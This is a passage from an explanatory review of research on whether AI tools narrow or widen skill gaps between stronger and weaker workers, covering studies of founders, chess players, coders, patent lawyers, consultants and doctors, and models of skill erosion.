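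*AI That Helps Us Help Each Other* (Huang, Easterday and Gerber, 2025) tested a system that prompts new founders to reflect on their risks and helps human mentors prepare for meetings. The meetings became deeper and more focused, but users worried about misdiagnosis. The study was exploratory and didn't measure whether the founders' businesses did better.

### Trials since the Kenyan experiment

The largest recent trial involved 515 fast-growing startups. Kim, Kim and Koning (2026, *Mapping AI into Production*) gave a random group of them case studies of how other firms had reorganised their work around AI. Every firm had access to leading AI models and technical training, and the control group attended workshops on general entrepreneurship (Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, *Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?*). Because all the firms had the same access, the trial tested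 the effect of knowing where to use AI.

Firms that saw the case studies found 44% more uses for AI, were 18% more likely to win paying customers and earned 1.9 times as much revenue. The revenue gains were largest at the 90th percentile and above, so outcomes became more unequal. Unlike the Kenyan result, this does not show that initially stronger firms gained more, because the percentiles rank firms by their final revenue. The same pattern would appear if 50 average startups had each found an excellent use for AI and jumped ahead.

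The trial with founders also suggests that people can learn some "opportunity judgement", Agrawal and colleagues' term for the ability to spot what is worth improving. Examples from other firms were enough to change where the founders looked for improvements. But these founders were ambitious and had technical support, and a Kenyan shopkeeper might need more help.

Other studies report encouraging results but don't compare weak and strong businesses. *AI for social good*, Marsheck's review for the research network J-PAL, describes Czech firms whose profits grew after their workers were trained to use AI. It also describes a Chinese shopping site where an AI tool chose training materials for new sellers based on their sales data. These sellers earned more than sellers who were not offered training, but this doesn't show that tailoring the materials helped, since ordinary training might have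 done as well.

*Improving Entrepreneurial Skills by Practicing with AI* (2026) tested practice with an AI tool instead of advice. The 36 students who had practised scored 67.6% on a final business plan, compared with 60.5% for 16 students who hadn't (p = 0.047). The sample is tiny, and a good plan doesn't guarantee a profitable business.

Better tests are under way. *Testing an LLM-Based Intervention Tool in Uganda* (Anderson, 2026) describes a trial that gives entrepreneurs in Kampala an AI mentor designed to help them understand their customers and increase demand. Innovations for Poverty Action is running a trial in Tanzania in which some business owners get digital training, some get an AI adviser that answers spoken questions in Kiswahili, and some get both. If weak owners need training before they can use AI advice well, getting both should help them more than the adviser alone. The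 results are due in 2027.

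## Who chooses to use the tools, and how well

In most experiments, researchers decide who gets a tool and encourage those people to use it. At work, people often decide for themselves. Some never open the tool, some use it only for certain tasks, and some check its answers more carefully than others. These choices make the tool's effects harder to measure, and they also change the skill gap, because a tool mostly helps the people who use it.

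### How uneven use can reverse a tool's effect

Suppose that, without a tool, a weak worker finishes 10 tasks a week and a strong worker finishes 20. With the tool, the weak worker finishes 4 more and the strong worker 2 more.

| Who uses the tool | Weak workers' average | Strong workers' average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| Everyone | 14 | 22 | 8 |
| 20% of weak and 60% of strong workers | 10.8 | 21.2 | 10.4 |

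The tool adds 4 tasks for each weak worker who uses it and 2 for each strong one, so the gap narrows if everyone uses it. In the last row, 20% of weak workers and 60% of strong workers use it, so the weak group gains 0.8 tasks on average, the strong group gains 1.2, and the gap widens. With these gains, the gap widens whenever strong workers are more than twice as likely as weak ones to use the tool. An experiment in which everyone used it would correctly find that weak workers gain more, but an employer whose workers used it at the rates in the last row would be wrong to expect the gap to narrow.

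Low use doesn't always widen the gap. Most of the Yokohama taxi drivers never tried their tool, but skilled and less skilled drivers used it about equally often, so the gap between them hardly changed.

### Chess players who could ask for feedback

Riedl and Bogert (2024), in *Who Benefits from AI?*, studied voluntary use of AI feedback by 52,000 people on Lichess, a free chess website, over more than five years. Players can ask for an analysis of their game by Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any human. It shows how much each move helped or hurt and what the best move would have been. The analysis is available only after the game, so any benefit has to come from learning.

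The website records whether someone analysed a game but not who did. Riedl and Bogert therefore used up to 50 games per player against computer opponents, where the person asking for feedback was almost certainly the human player. Players asked for feedback on 15% of these games, but 71% never asked.

Players asked about 21% of the games they won but only 11% of those they lost, although they can usually learn more from a loss. Stronger players were less reluctant to look at their losses. A rating one standard deviation higher raised the odds of asking about a lost game by about 23%, a modest rise from an 11% chance to about 13%.

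### Why the learning gain vanished

Analysing losses at first seemed to help. The researchers scored the accuracy of each player's moves from 0 to 100 (the average was 88) and compared games by the same player. Players' later accuracy was 0.05 points higher for each loss they had analysed and 0.05 points lower for each win they had analysed.

But someone who takes chess more seriously for a few weeks may both analyse more losses and practise more. Comparing players with themselves doesn't solve this problem, because motivation changes over time. Riedl and Bogert needed differences in use that had nothing to do with motivation, so they relied on two other predictors of use. One was whether the player had used the feature before, since people can't use a feature they don't know about. The other was how many games everyone else analysed that day, which should fall when the website has technical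 problems.

Riedl and Bogert used these facts to predict whether a player would ask for feedback, and treated the difference between the prediction and what the player did as a sign of motivation. They made a similar adjustment for the motivation to ask about lost games. After these corrections, the estimated effect of feedback was about zero for both wins and losses. They conclude that motivated players would have learned just as much without feedback, perhaps by using the website's puzzles.

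The correction may not cleanly separate earlier use of the feature from motivation, because keen players probably explore a website's features sooner. The study also follows most players for only a short time (50 games took 53 days on average), so it could miss benefits that take years to build up.

### How the gap could widen without any learning

Riedl and Bogert also report that access to feedback widened the skill gap. They used a machine-learning method to estimate how the link between feedback and improvement varied across players. Each analysed game was associated with a gain of 0.037 points of accuracy for the stronger half of players and 0.021 for the weaker half.

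Riedl and Bogert acknowledge that these figures aren't corrected for motivation. The figures describe how players who used feedback improved, whatever the reason. If feedback has no effect on learning, the stronger players would have pulled ahead without it, and taking it away would not narrow the gap. The researchers argue that the pattern still matters because feedback is currently one way motivated players extend their lead. That may be true, but it doesn't show that the tool caused the gap to grow.

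The difference is also small. After analysing ten games, a stronger player would be 0.37 points more accurate on a 100-point scale and a weaker one 0.21 points, which would widen the gap by 0.16 points. The average player analysed only about one game.

### What carries over from chess to professions

Chess is good for studying motivation because players have few other reasons not to use a tool. The feedback is free, players know it is excellent, and no employer forbids it. Even the best players could learn from it, since Riedl and Bogert calculate that Magnus Carlsen at his peak would beat the program in only about 12 games out of 1,000. If most people still don't ask for feedback, a firm can't assume that its staff will seek it out just because it is available.

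The study provides much less evidence about tools that help with the work itself. A tired employee who pastes in a good draft from ChatGPT has a better document straight away, even if they learn nothing, whereas a chess player who skims an analysis they asked for gains nothing. Motivation should therefore matter more for learning from a tool than for producing better work with it.

Most professionals also have less choice about using a tool than chess players do. A manager may require them to use it, train them or pay them for better results. In the call centre that Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied, agents saw suggestions during their paid work, and those who followed the suggestions closely stayed faster when the tool was down. People may learn more from advice they have to act on at once than from a review they can skip.

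### Unequal use among Danish workers

For *The unequal adoption of ChatGPT exacerbates existing inequalities among workers*, Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed 18,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations between November 2023 and January 2024 and linked their answers to official records of earnings and work history. About 41% had used ChatGPT for work, ranging from 65% of marketing professionals to 12% of financial advisers.

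Within the same occupation, less experienced workers used ChatGPT more. Workers with ten more years in the job were about 14 percentage points less likely to use it, or 6 points less likely when compared with people of the same age, gender, earnings and wealth. If newcomers also gain more from ChatGPT, this difference in use would narrow the gap between them and experienced staff.

By contrast, among otherwise similar workers, someone who had earned twice as much before ChatGPT came out was about 6 percentage points more likely to have used it. Humlum and Vestergaard take this as a sign that more able workers are more likely to use the tool. But the difference is too small to reverse a strong equalising effect. If 40% of lower earners and 46% of higher earners use ChatGPT, it still narrows the gap between the two groups as long as lower earners who use it gain more than 1.15 times as much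 as higher earners who do.

The largest difference was between men and women. Women were 16 percentage points less likely than men in the same occupation to have used ChatGPT at work. The difference was still 12 points between men and women who shared a workplace and had similar tasks and other characteristics.

Lack of awareness of the benefits doesn't fully explain who used ChatGPT. Workers were about twice as likely to say that it saves experts less time as to say that it saves experts more. Even among workers who thought it could halve the time a task takes, only about 23% planned to use it for that task within two weeks. Humlum and Vestergaard told a randomly chosen group how much time experts thought ChatGPT could save, but this didn't change how much the group used it. The reasons workers gave most often for not using it were employers' restrictions and a need for training. An employer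 could therefore change who uses a tool, so "self-selection" is a slightly misleading name for the pattern.

The survey measured use but not later output or pay. It covers ChatGPT's first year, and Humlum told PsyPost that the inequalities could narrow or widen as more workers adopt such tools.

### Newcomers who use AI more but gain less

The programmers who use AI most don't seem to be the ones who gain most from it. Daniotti et al. (2026), in *Who is using AI to code?*, trained software to recognise AI-written code and applied it to more than 30 million contributions by about 160,000 developers on GitHub, a website for sharing code. By the end of 2024, AI was writing an estimated 29% of new functions (small, self-contained pieces of a program) in the United States. Developers new to GitHub used it for 37% of their code, compared with 27% for the longest-standing members.

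The researchers then compared each developer's output in different quarters. Moving from no AI-written code to 29% was associated with a 3.6% increase in commits (saved sets of code changes). The increase was 6.2% for senior developers and not statistically significant for early-career developers. Senior developers also accounted for most of the increase in work with unfamiliar software libraries. Daniotti et al. suggest that experienced developers are quicker to interpret AI-written code and spot its mistakes.

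If these differences are causal, giving juniors more access would do little to help them catch up, since they already use AI more. But the differences may not be causal, because the developers chose when to use AI. Someone starting a large project might use AI more and also submit more code, and this could happen more often among senior developers. The number of commits is also a poor measure of quality, and years on GitHub are a rough measure of experience, because a veteran programmer can open a new account.

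The result also conflicts with the company trials of GitHub Copilot, where less experienced developers gained more. Those trials used random assignment, so they are better evidence about cause and effect, although their estimates are noisy. The type of work may explain part of the conflict. Employees usually get their tasks from someone else, whereas open-source contributors often choose what to work on. In Agrawal and colleagues' model, tools favour more able people when workers have to find the problem themselves.

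### Long-standing users of Claude

Anthropic has published several analyses of how people use its model Claude. The company benefits if people believe that practice with Claude helps, and it relies on Claude to judge most of the conversations. The data are still useful because few outsiders can see how so many people use an assistant.

In its March Economic Index report, Anthropic (2026) compared people who had signed up at least six months earlier with newer users. The longer-standing users were about 5 percentage points more likely to have a successful conversation, partly because they brought different tasks. Within the same narrow type of task, the gap was about 3 points. It was about 4 points after further adjustments for the model they chose, their purpose and their country.

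Anthropic suggests that people may learn to use Claude better with practice, which would give early users a growing advantage. But it also notes that early users may have been different from the start, and that people who found Claude unhelpful may have stopped using it. Suppose half of all new users succeed in 60% of their conversations and the other half in 70%, for an average of 65%. If the less successful half all quit within six months, those who stay will average 70%, 5 points more than new users, even though nobody has improved. Following the same people from their first day would help to separate these explanations.

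An earlier Economic Index report by Anthropic found that Claude's answers tend to match the education level of the user's prompt. A less educated user might therefore get a simpler answer to the same problem, which could be a disadvantage or could make the answer easier to use.

In Anthropic's *What 81,000 people told us about the economics of AI* (2026), some respondents said who had benefited from their higher productivity. Among them, 80% of senior professionals mentioned a benefit to themselves, compared with 60% of early-career workers. These percentages don't measure how much each group's productivity rose, since a junior employee may become much faster and simply get more work to do.

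People in the highest- and lowest-paid occupations reported the largest productivity gains in the survey, so it doesn't show that benefits rise steadily with pay. Some low-paid respondents were describing side projects. One delivery driver, for example, was starting an online shop. Such gains may change someone's career without narrowing any gap among delivery drivers. All the respondents were Claude users who chose to answer, and it was clear who benefited in only about a quarter of the interviews. Claude also inferred career stage from what people happened to mention.

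### Do coding agents favour people who can specify and check?

An autocomplete tool suggests the next few lines while a developer types. A coding agent takes an instruction, such as "add a login page", then edits files, runs the program and tries to fix its own errors. With an agent, the developer types less and spends more time specifying the task and checking the result. If experienced developers are better at both, agents should help them more, relative to less experienced developers, than autocomplete did.

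In the Copilot trials by Cui and colleagues, which tested autocomplete, less experienced developers gained more than senior ones, who gained 8% to 13%, according to MIT Sloan. The economist Suproteem Sarkar found a different pattern in a study of tens of thousands of users of Cursor, the code editor used in METR's first trial. Schulz, writing for the company that makes Cursor, reports in *The productivity impact of coding agents* that junior developers accepted more autocomplete suggestions, but senior developers accepted more of the code that agents wrote.

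An extra 6.6 years of experience (one standard deviation) was associated with a 6% higher rate of accepting agents' code, for example 53% instead of 50%. The newsletter RDEL's *What skills become most valuable when developers work with AI agents?* reports that the difference remained after Sarkar adjusted for role, sector and seniority. More experienced developers were also more likely to plan before asking for code.

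Experienced developers may accept more code because they give clearer instructions and get better results, but they may also choose easier tasks for the agent or feel confident enough to check less, so accepting more code doesn't necessarily mean they gain more. The study found that companies merged 39% more code changes after the agent became Cursor's default, with no significant rise in the share they later reversed. That result covers whole companies, so it doesn't show whether senior or junior developers produced the increase.

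Two other studies give some evidence on how developers check agents' work. *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?* (2026) examined 6,819 accepted code changes written by agents in open-source projects. Core developers, who do much of a project's work, more often suggested alternative solutions when reviewing agents' code and were more successful at getting changes merged. Peripheral developers, who contribute less, tended to merge changes even when the checks were incomplete. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025) observed 13 experienced developers and surveyed 99. These developers planned the work, supervised agents closely, and avoided using them for complex tasks or a program's most important logic. But the study included no beginners for comparison.

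Beginners don't always check AI output less than experienced colleagues do. In *From Junior to Senior* (2026), a small qualitative study, junior developers split work into small steps and compared an AI agent's answers with web searches, a second model or colleagues' advice. Senior developers rated their confidence in judging AI-written code from 3 to 5, and juniors rated theirs from 2 to 5. Some juniors may make up for weaker judgement with extra checking, which would reduce mistakes but use up some of the time the agent saves.

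### Success with Claude Code

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), the largest study of expertise and agents, covers about 400,000 sessions with the company's coding agent, Claude Code, between October 2025 and April 2026. People made about 70% of the decisions on what to do but only 20% of those on how to do it. Claude rated each user's expertise in the task, so an accountant who knew exactly which rules a program had to enforce could count as an expert without knowing how to code.

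A session in the table counts as a verified success if Claude judged it successful and found firm evidence, such as a passed test. The comparisons are between sessions from the same month with similar kinds of work, task value and subject.

| Outcome | Novices | More expert users |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success | 15% | 28% to 33% (intermediate and above) |
| At least partial success | 77% | 91% to 92% (intermediate and above) |
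| Verified success after running into trouble | 4% | 15% (experts) |
| Gave up after running into trouble | 19% | 5% to 7% (everyone else) |

Most of the difference is between novices and intermediate users, so a working knowledge of the subject seems to bring most of the benefit. The agent also did more per prompt for experts, typically taking 12 actions, compared with 5 for novices.

Training in software mattered less. People in software-related jobs had verified success in 34% of sessions that produced code, compared with 29% for everyone else. This fits Agrawal and colleagues' distinction, since the agent seems to replace much of the skill of writing code but not the ability to decide what the code should do. But self-selection may make the difference between occupations look too small, because a lawyer who chooses to use a coding agent probably knows more about software than most lawyers.

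The ratings are also partly circular. Claude judged expertise and success from the same transcript, and one sign of expertise was whether the user corrected Claude more than Claude corrected the user. Someone whose session went smoothly could therefore look more expert. Experts may also run more tests, which would produce more evidence of success even if their code were no better.

Above all, the study doesn't show what anyone could have done without the agent. Suppose novices would have succeeded 1% of the time alone and experts 25%. Success rates of 15% and 33% with the agent would then mean the gap had narrowed from 24 points to 18. But if novices would have succeeded 10% of the time alone and experts 20%, the same results would mean the gap had grown from 10 points to 18. People with more expertise clearly get better results from Claude Code, but that alone doesn't mean agents widen the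 skill gap.

### Evidence that less active developers gain more

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, come closer to measuring the gain. They studied more than 100,000 GitHub developers and compared each person who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from one year earlier. Autocomplete raised the number of commits by about 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the developer brought the total increase to about 140%, and adding agents that work independently brought it to 180%. These effects were larger for less active developers, which seems to count against the claim that agents favour the strongest.

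But less active developers aren't necessarily less able. A senior engineer may work mostly on private company projects and rarely post code in public. The effects are also percentages, so less active developers could see a larger percentage gain and still fall further behind in the number of commits.

Much of the extra code also never reached users. Commits rose by 180%, but the number of projects developers worked on rose by 50% and published releases by 30%. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to work that people still have to do, such as reviewing changes before release. If experienced developers are better at that work, they could keep an advantage in finished software even as beginners catch up in how much code they write.

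A direct test would measure how well people specify and check work, then randomly assign them to work with or without an agent. *A Field Experiment on the Future of Software Development*, a Stanford trial that ran in July and August 2026, addresses the related question of which skills make a developer effective when AI may have lowered the technical barrier to writing code.

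## What remains when the tool is taken away

A developer can get more done with a coding agent without becoming a better programmer. To find out whether the developer's own skill has improved, researchers have to take the tool away and compare the developer with similar people who never had it. Doing this separately for weaker and stronger developers shows whether a gap that narrowed with the tool also narrowed without it.

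Few studies measure the lasting effect on the skill gap once the tool is taken away. The Argentine experiment tested people without AI only minutes after the task, and the software outages in the call centre didn't allow a comparison by skill. A trial with patent lawyers comes closest. It ran for three months and tested junior and senior lawyers separately, although few juniors finished it.

### Three months of patent drafting

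A patent application describes an invention and sets out claims, the sentences that define what the patent protects. One careless word can narrow that protection, so lawyers usually practise for years under a senior colleague before they write claims well. In *Does AI Assistance Enhance or Erode Expertise?*, Autor, Rodchenko and colleagues (2026) followed 133 patent lawyers at 11 American firms. They randomly chose 90 to receive InFlow, an unreleased Google writing assistant that could rewrite passages, comment on a draft and look for inconsistencies. The other 43 worked without generative AI until the trial ended.

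The lawyers drafted one patent from an inventor's notes and drawings about 10 days after they started, and another after about 90 days. The InFlow group could use the tool both times. Everyone then reviewed a patent draft without AI. Park (2026) describes this review in *Google과 NBER이 공개한 특허변호사 133명과 AI의 협업 실험 결과*, a summary on a Korean programmers' forum. The draft was full of errors, and the lawyers had to correct it and list its strengths and weaknesses. In such reviews, patent lawyers look for words like "must" and "essential", which can unnecessarily narrow a patent's scope.

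Two patent lawyers from a separate firm graded each piece of work without knowing who had used AI. Their scores correlated moderately (0.47 to 0.59). Seniors were lawyers with at least seven years' experience.

| Task | Who could use AI | Effect of having InFlow |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting, about day 10 | InFlow group | +0.34 SD, more for juniors |
| Drafting, about day 90 | InFlow group | +0.38 SD, more for juniors |
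| Reviewing, about day 90 | Nobody | Seniors +0.45 SD, juniors no average gain |

InFlow therefore narrowed the gap in drafting. If the estimates for reviewing are right, it also widened the gap in unaided skill by about 0.45 SD. Autor told *Fortune* that AI was "a performance equalizer, but a skill-disequalizer" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *The economist behind the 'China shock' tackles Gen Z's AI paradox*).

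"No average gain" means that juniors who had used InFlow reviewed the draft about as well as juniors who had spent the same three months working without it. Both groups may have improved in that time. InFlow didn't help juniors learn faster on average, but the trial found no sign that it made them worse.

The average also doesn't show how much the juniors differed. Google Research's *Does better work always mean better workers?* reports that those who had used InFlow got more high scores and more low scores than those who hadn't. Some may have learned a lot from the tool, while others may have relied on it instead of thinking for themselves.

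### How much 24 junior lawyers can show

Only 24 juniors did the review task, 17 who had used InFlow and 7 who hadn't. With groups that small, the margin of error on the effect is roughly 0.9 SD either way, so InFlow could have helped the juniors as much as it helped the seniors, or harmed them considerably. The same rough calculation gives a margin of about 1 SD for the difference between the two effects and about 0.5 SD for the 67 seniors, so even the seniors' gain is borderline. The researchers' own estimates may be more precise if they adjust for differences between firms, but the claim that AI widened the gap in unaided skill is much less certain than the claim that it improved drafts. The wider spread of the juniors' scores is also hard to judge against a comparison group of seven.

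The plan that Autor (2025) registered in *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers* allowed for up to 350 participants and included review tasks at both the start and the end, but the trial tested reviewing only at the end. If two or three of the seven juniors without InFlow were already excellent reviewers, their scores could have hidden a real benefit, and the researchers had no earlier review scores to correct for this.

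About a third of the lawyers also dropped out. In *AI improved patent drafts, but lasting skill gains depended on experience*, Nordqvist (2026) reports that 91 of the 133 completed everything. Completion rates were similar with InFlow (69%) and without it (67%), which is reassuring, but different kinds of lawyers may have left each group.

Google built the tool, ran and paid for the trial, and employed six of the seven researchers. Autor, an MIT economist, was a visiting fellow at the company. The firms regularly draft patents for Google, and according to the registration, the company made the InFlow group twice as large partly to meet its user-growth goals. Google's involvement is a good reason to want an independent trial, especially of the drafting gains. It is less likely to explain the juniors' result, because Google had no obvious interest in finding that its tool didn't help juniors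 learn.

The choice of test may matter more, because AI had generated the flawed draft and the InFlow group had just spent three months working with AI-written text. They may have learned where such text tends to go wrong without becoming better judges of patents in general. Seniors could have learned this faster because they already knew what a good claim looks like. Reviewing is also closer to senior lawyers' daily work, so a test of drafting without AI might have shown a different result for juniors.

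### Data science with and without ChatGPT

Most patent lawyers in the trial were improving a skill they already had. Wiles, Krayer and colleagues, in *Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*, tested whether AI could give people a new one. They asked consultants at BCG to do data-science tasks that the firm would normally give to a specialist. A randomly chosen group got GPT-4 through ChatGPT and 20 minutes of training in it. The others got 20 minutes of training in public resources such as Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions. The researchers designed the tasks so that ChatGPT couldn't solve them alone.

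Consultants had 90 minutes for each of two tasks. Those with ChatGPT scored 49 percentage points higher than those without it in coding, 20 higher in statistics and 17 higher in prediction. As a group they still fell short of data scientists who did the same tasks without AI. Consultants who already knew some coding matched the data scientists in coding and statistics, but not in prediction. The comparison favours the consultants, because a data scientist at work could use ChatGPT too.

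Everyone then answered technical questions on similar topics without ChatGPT. The consultants who had used it did no better than the rest, although they had just handed in much better work. Their better work didn't come with better knowledge, but both groups may have learned something, since both had spent up to three hours on data science.

The consultants who had used ChatGPT also became more overconfident about its abilities than the others, and worse at guessing which problems it could and couldn't solve. In the model of right and wrong advice, that would make them less likely to catch its mistakes. They seem to have come to trust ChatGPT too much after a few hours of using it successfully.

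The researchers' draft describes a trial of 986 consultants, 487 of whom submitted work, but its abstract gives a figure of 573. About half the participants are therefore missing from the comparison of scores. If weaker consultants were more likely to give up without ChatGPT, those who remained in the group without it would be unusually able, and the comparison would understate what ChatGPT users had gained or learned.

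### Learning a programming library

In the consultants' trial, people learned about as much with AI as without it, but programmers in another experiment learned less with it. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asked 52 developers to do two short tasks with Trio, a library of ready-made code for programs that do several things at once. None had used Trio before. Half had a chat assistant running on GPT-4o, which could write correct code for both tasks on request. All the developers had up to 35 minutes, were told to finish as fast as possible, and then took a quiz without AI.

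The developers with the assistant averaged about 50% on the quiz and those without it averaged 67%, a difference of 0.74 SD that is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.010). The quiz tested whether they understood Trio's main ideas, could read code that used it and could find errors. A developer needs all three skills to check code written by an AI. The assistant didn't make the developers significantly faster either, partly because some spent over 30% of the available time writing questions to it.

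Shen and Tamkin think the group without the assistant learned more because they ran into errors and had to fix them alone, which fits the theory that people learn through effort. The instruction to hurry may have made the loss in learning larger than it would be for someone with time to study the assistant's code.

The researchers also watched the screen recordings and sorted the developers with the assistant by how they used it.

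| Use of the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Got code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Had the assistant write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Started alone, then handed over more and more | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
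| Had the assistant find and fix the errors | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

The 12 people in the top three rows averaged about 69%, roughly the same as developers without AI, while the 12 in the bottom three averaged about 33%. The loss therefore occurred mainly among the developers who handed the coding or debugging to the AI.

These groups are tiny, and *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) notes that the experiment includes no formal test of where the loss occurred. People also chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked about concepts may have been keener to learn, or have understood more to begin with, and might have scored 65% however they had worked. Random assignment shows that having the assistant reduced learning on average, but it can't show that asking different questions would have prevented this.

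The experiment doesn't compare weaker developers' loss with that of stronger ones. InfoQ (2026) describes the participants as mostly junior, but more than half had at least seven years' coding experience, and only four had three years or less. AI would widen the gap in unaided skill if weaker developers were more likely to hand their work over to it. Less educated participants in the Argentine experiment pasted in the assistant's text more often, though programmers may behave differently.

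### Experienced doctors and colonoscopies

Established professionals could also lose a skill they already have, and the best-known evidence of this is a study from Poland. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. At the end of 2021, four Polish centres introduced AI that marks possible growths on the screen. Doctors then did some examinations with it and others without it, depending on the date.

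In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) looked only at examinations done without AI. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before AI was introduced, and in 22.4% of 648 patients in the three months after. The fall of 6 percentage points is unlikely to be due to chance (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). One possible reason is that doctors who had got used to the AI's marks on the screen searched less carefully without them.

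But anything else that changed at the same time could have caused the fall. The centres did 795 colonoscopies in the first period and about 1,380 in the second, including those with AI, so doctors may have been busier and rushed. The later patients may also have had fewer adenomas. With AI, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, down from 28.4% without it a few months earlier. Randomised trials have generally found that these tools raise detection, so something besides the tool may have changed.

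The study had no comparison group of doctors who never got AI. If such doctors' detection rate had also dropped by 6 points that winter, the tool would not explain the drop. Centres that introduce AI at different dates could provide such a comparison, as the staggered rollout to support agents did.

Even if AI caused the whole fall, the study can't show whether the best doctors lost less skill than the rest, or whether trainees would have lost more. All 19 doctors were experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each.

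### Law students who did better afterwards

Practice with AI can also help people work without it later. In the American Arbitration Association's podcast *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*, the law professor Daniel Schwarcz describes a randomised trial in which students brought together legal materials, applied legal rules to a problem and revised their analysis. Students who used AI early on did better later, even after they had lost access to it, which surprised the researchers. The podcast also discusses the risks of using AI to revise a finished analysis.

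The students may have done better because AI helped them understand the materials and they carried that understanding into the next stage, as people in the Argentine experiment seem to have done. That is useful, since lawyers work on the same case for months. But a student who understands one set of cases better hasn't necessarily become better at reading cases. Testing the students on a new legal problem some weeks later would show whether they had.

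Law students gained even though they know less than junior patent lawyers, which counts against a simple rule that AI teaches experts and not beginners. How people use the tool may matter more than how experienced they are. The students used AI to understand the law before they had to apply it, whereas the patent lawyers used it mainly to produce and improve text.

People had the same worry about pocket calculators decades ago. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* cites two reviews, of 79 and 54 classroom studies, which found that calculators improved pupils' skills in calculation and problem solving. But in the older review, by Hembree and Dessart, sustained calculator use seemed to hold back basic skills among fourth graders, who are about nine or ten. Older pupils had already learned arithmetic and still had to decide which calculation to do. A language model can make that decision too, so the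 benefits found for calculators may not carry over to language models.

### When a short-run gain leads into a trap

Firms might keep using a tool heavily even if it erodes their workers' skill. *The Augmentation Trap* (Caosun and Aral, 2026) offers a model that explains why. In the model, a decision-maker, such as a manager, chooses how heavily a worker uses AI. Heavier use raises output now but reduces skill later. Part of the tool's benefit is the same for every worker, and part depends on the worker's expertise and so shrinks as skill fades.

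This simplified example includes only the part that is the same for everyone. Suppose a worker produces 10 units a year without AI, all from skill. The tool adds 4 units a year, but each year of use reduces the output from skill by 1 unit until only 4 remain.

| Year | Skill | Output with the tool | Total gain so far compared with no tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 14 | +4 |
| 3 | 8 | 12 | +9 |
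| 5 | 6 | 10 | +10 |
| 7 | 4 | 8 | +7 |
| 10 | 4 | 8 | +1 |
| 20 | 4 | 8 | −19 |

A worker who retires after ten years still gains slightly overall, despite producing less at the end than at the start, so using the tool could be a sensible choice. Using it throughout is a bad choice for a worker with 20 years left, but a manager who will move to another job in five years sees only the gain of 10.

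That conflict is the augmentation trap, which *The Capability Transfer* summarises as leaving the worker worse off over a lifetime than if AI had never existed. This can happen when the person who decides has a shorter time horizon than the worker, or when the firm ignores what the skill is worth to the worker. For example, a worker who wants to change employers may need to show what they can do without AI.

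The trap is hard for a firm to see because adopting the tool always raises output in the short run. It is also hard to leave. In year 6 of the example, the worker has a skill of 5 and produces 9 units with the tool. Giving up the tool would cut output to 5 until practice rebuilt the lost skill.

By the same arithmetic, beginners could fare worst. The tool immediately raises the output of a beginner with a skill of 4 from 4 to 8, and the beginner has no skill left to lose in this example. A short-sighted manager would therefore give it to beginners first. Without the tool, though, the beginner might have reached a skill of 10 within a few years. This loss won't appear in any record of past performance, because the beginner never acquired the skill. In the work of Aouad and colleagues, reduced effort leads to a similar long-run split between workers.

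The example assumes that the worker loses a tenth of the original skill each year, a rate chosen to keep the arithmetic easy. None of these trials measured how quickly skill fades in a real profession, and the patent trial found no average loss after three months. If skill faded much more slowly, or stopped fading at 7 instead of 4, the worker would gain from the tool every year.

A better tool can make it harder to stay in practice. *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026) models workers who learn in two ways, by staying involved in cases where the AI works and by doing the task alone when it fails. If the AI never works, they have no useful output to learn from. If it never fails, they get little practice alone. In one version, a fully engaged worker who is less skilled than the AI closes this share of the distance to it in each period:

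**share closed = φ × f × (1 − f)**

Here f is how often the AI fails and φ is how quickly the worker learns. The share is 0.25φ when the AI fails half the time, 0.09φ when it fails 10% of the time and about 0.01φ when it fails 1% of the time. Cutting failures from 10% to 1% reduces learning to about a ninth of its earlier level. The formula is an assumption, but it makes sense that people get less practice when a tool rarely fails. A firm with a very reliable tool might have to schedule work without it, much as airline pilots practise emergencies in a simulator.

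### Which ways of using a tool teach

The evidence favours uses in which people still do the part of the work they want to learn. In the coding experiment, developers who asked about concepts wrote the code themselves. The law students used AI to understand the materials and later had to apply the rules alone. A developer who asks the assistant to fix every error gets no practice at finding errors, however long the conversation lasts. That was the slowest way of using the assistant and produced the lowest quiz scores.

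Seeing a good answer doesn't seem to be enough to build a lasting skill. The consultants saw plenty of correct code but could not answer more questions afterwards. The chess players' analyses of their games had no clear effect either. Support agents who had followed the assistant's advice closely did stay faster during outages, but they had used that advice with customers.

Timing may also matter. *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (2026) argues for prompting people to think at the start of a task, when they set goals and break the work into parts for the AI. Someone who has already decided what a good answer needs can better judge the AI's answer. This approach is compatible with using AI from the first minute, as the law-student result may suggest doing, if the AI explains the material and the person decides what to do with it.

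The best way to learn with an AI tool probably changes as people become more skilled. Senior patent lawyers may have learned from criticising the AI's drafts because they knew why a phrase was wrong. A junior who can't yet spot the problem may just accept the phrase, and would learn more by writing a claim first and then comparing it with the tool's version. The University of Duisburg-Essen's *The Augmentation Trap Model* similarly recommends step-by-step support for novices and critical review for experts. This is reasonable, but none of these trials randomly assigned junior and senior staff to different ways of using the same tool.

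People can learn while using AI without taking much longer. In the coding experiment, those who asked only about concepts finished in 22 minutes on average and scored 65% on the quiz, while those who had the assistant write everything finished in 19.5 minutes and scored 39%. A manager who counted only finished tasks would still prefer the faster group.

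## From performance on a task to jobs and pay

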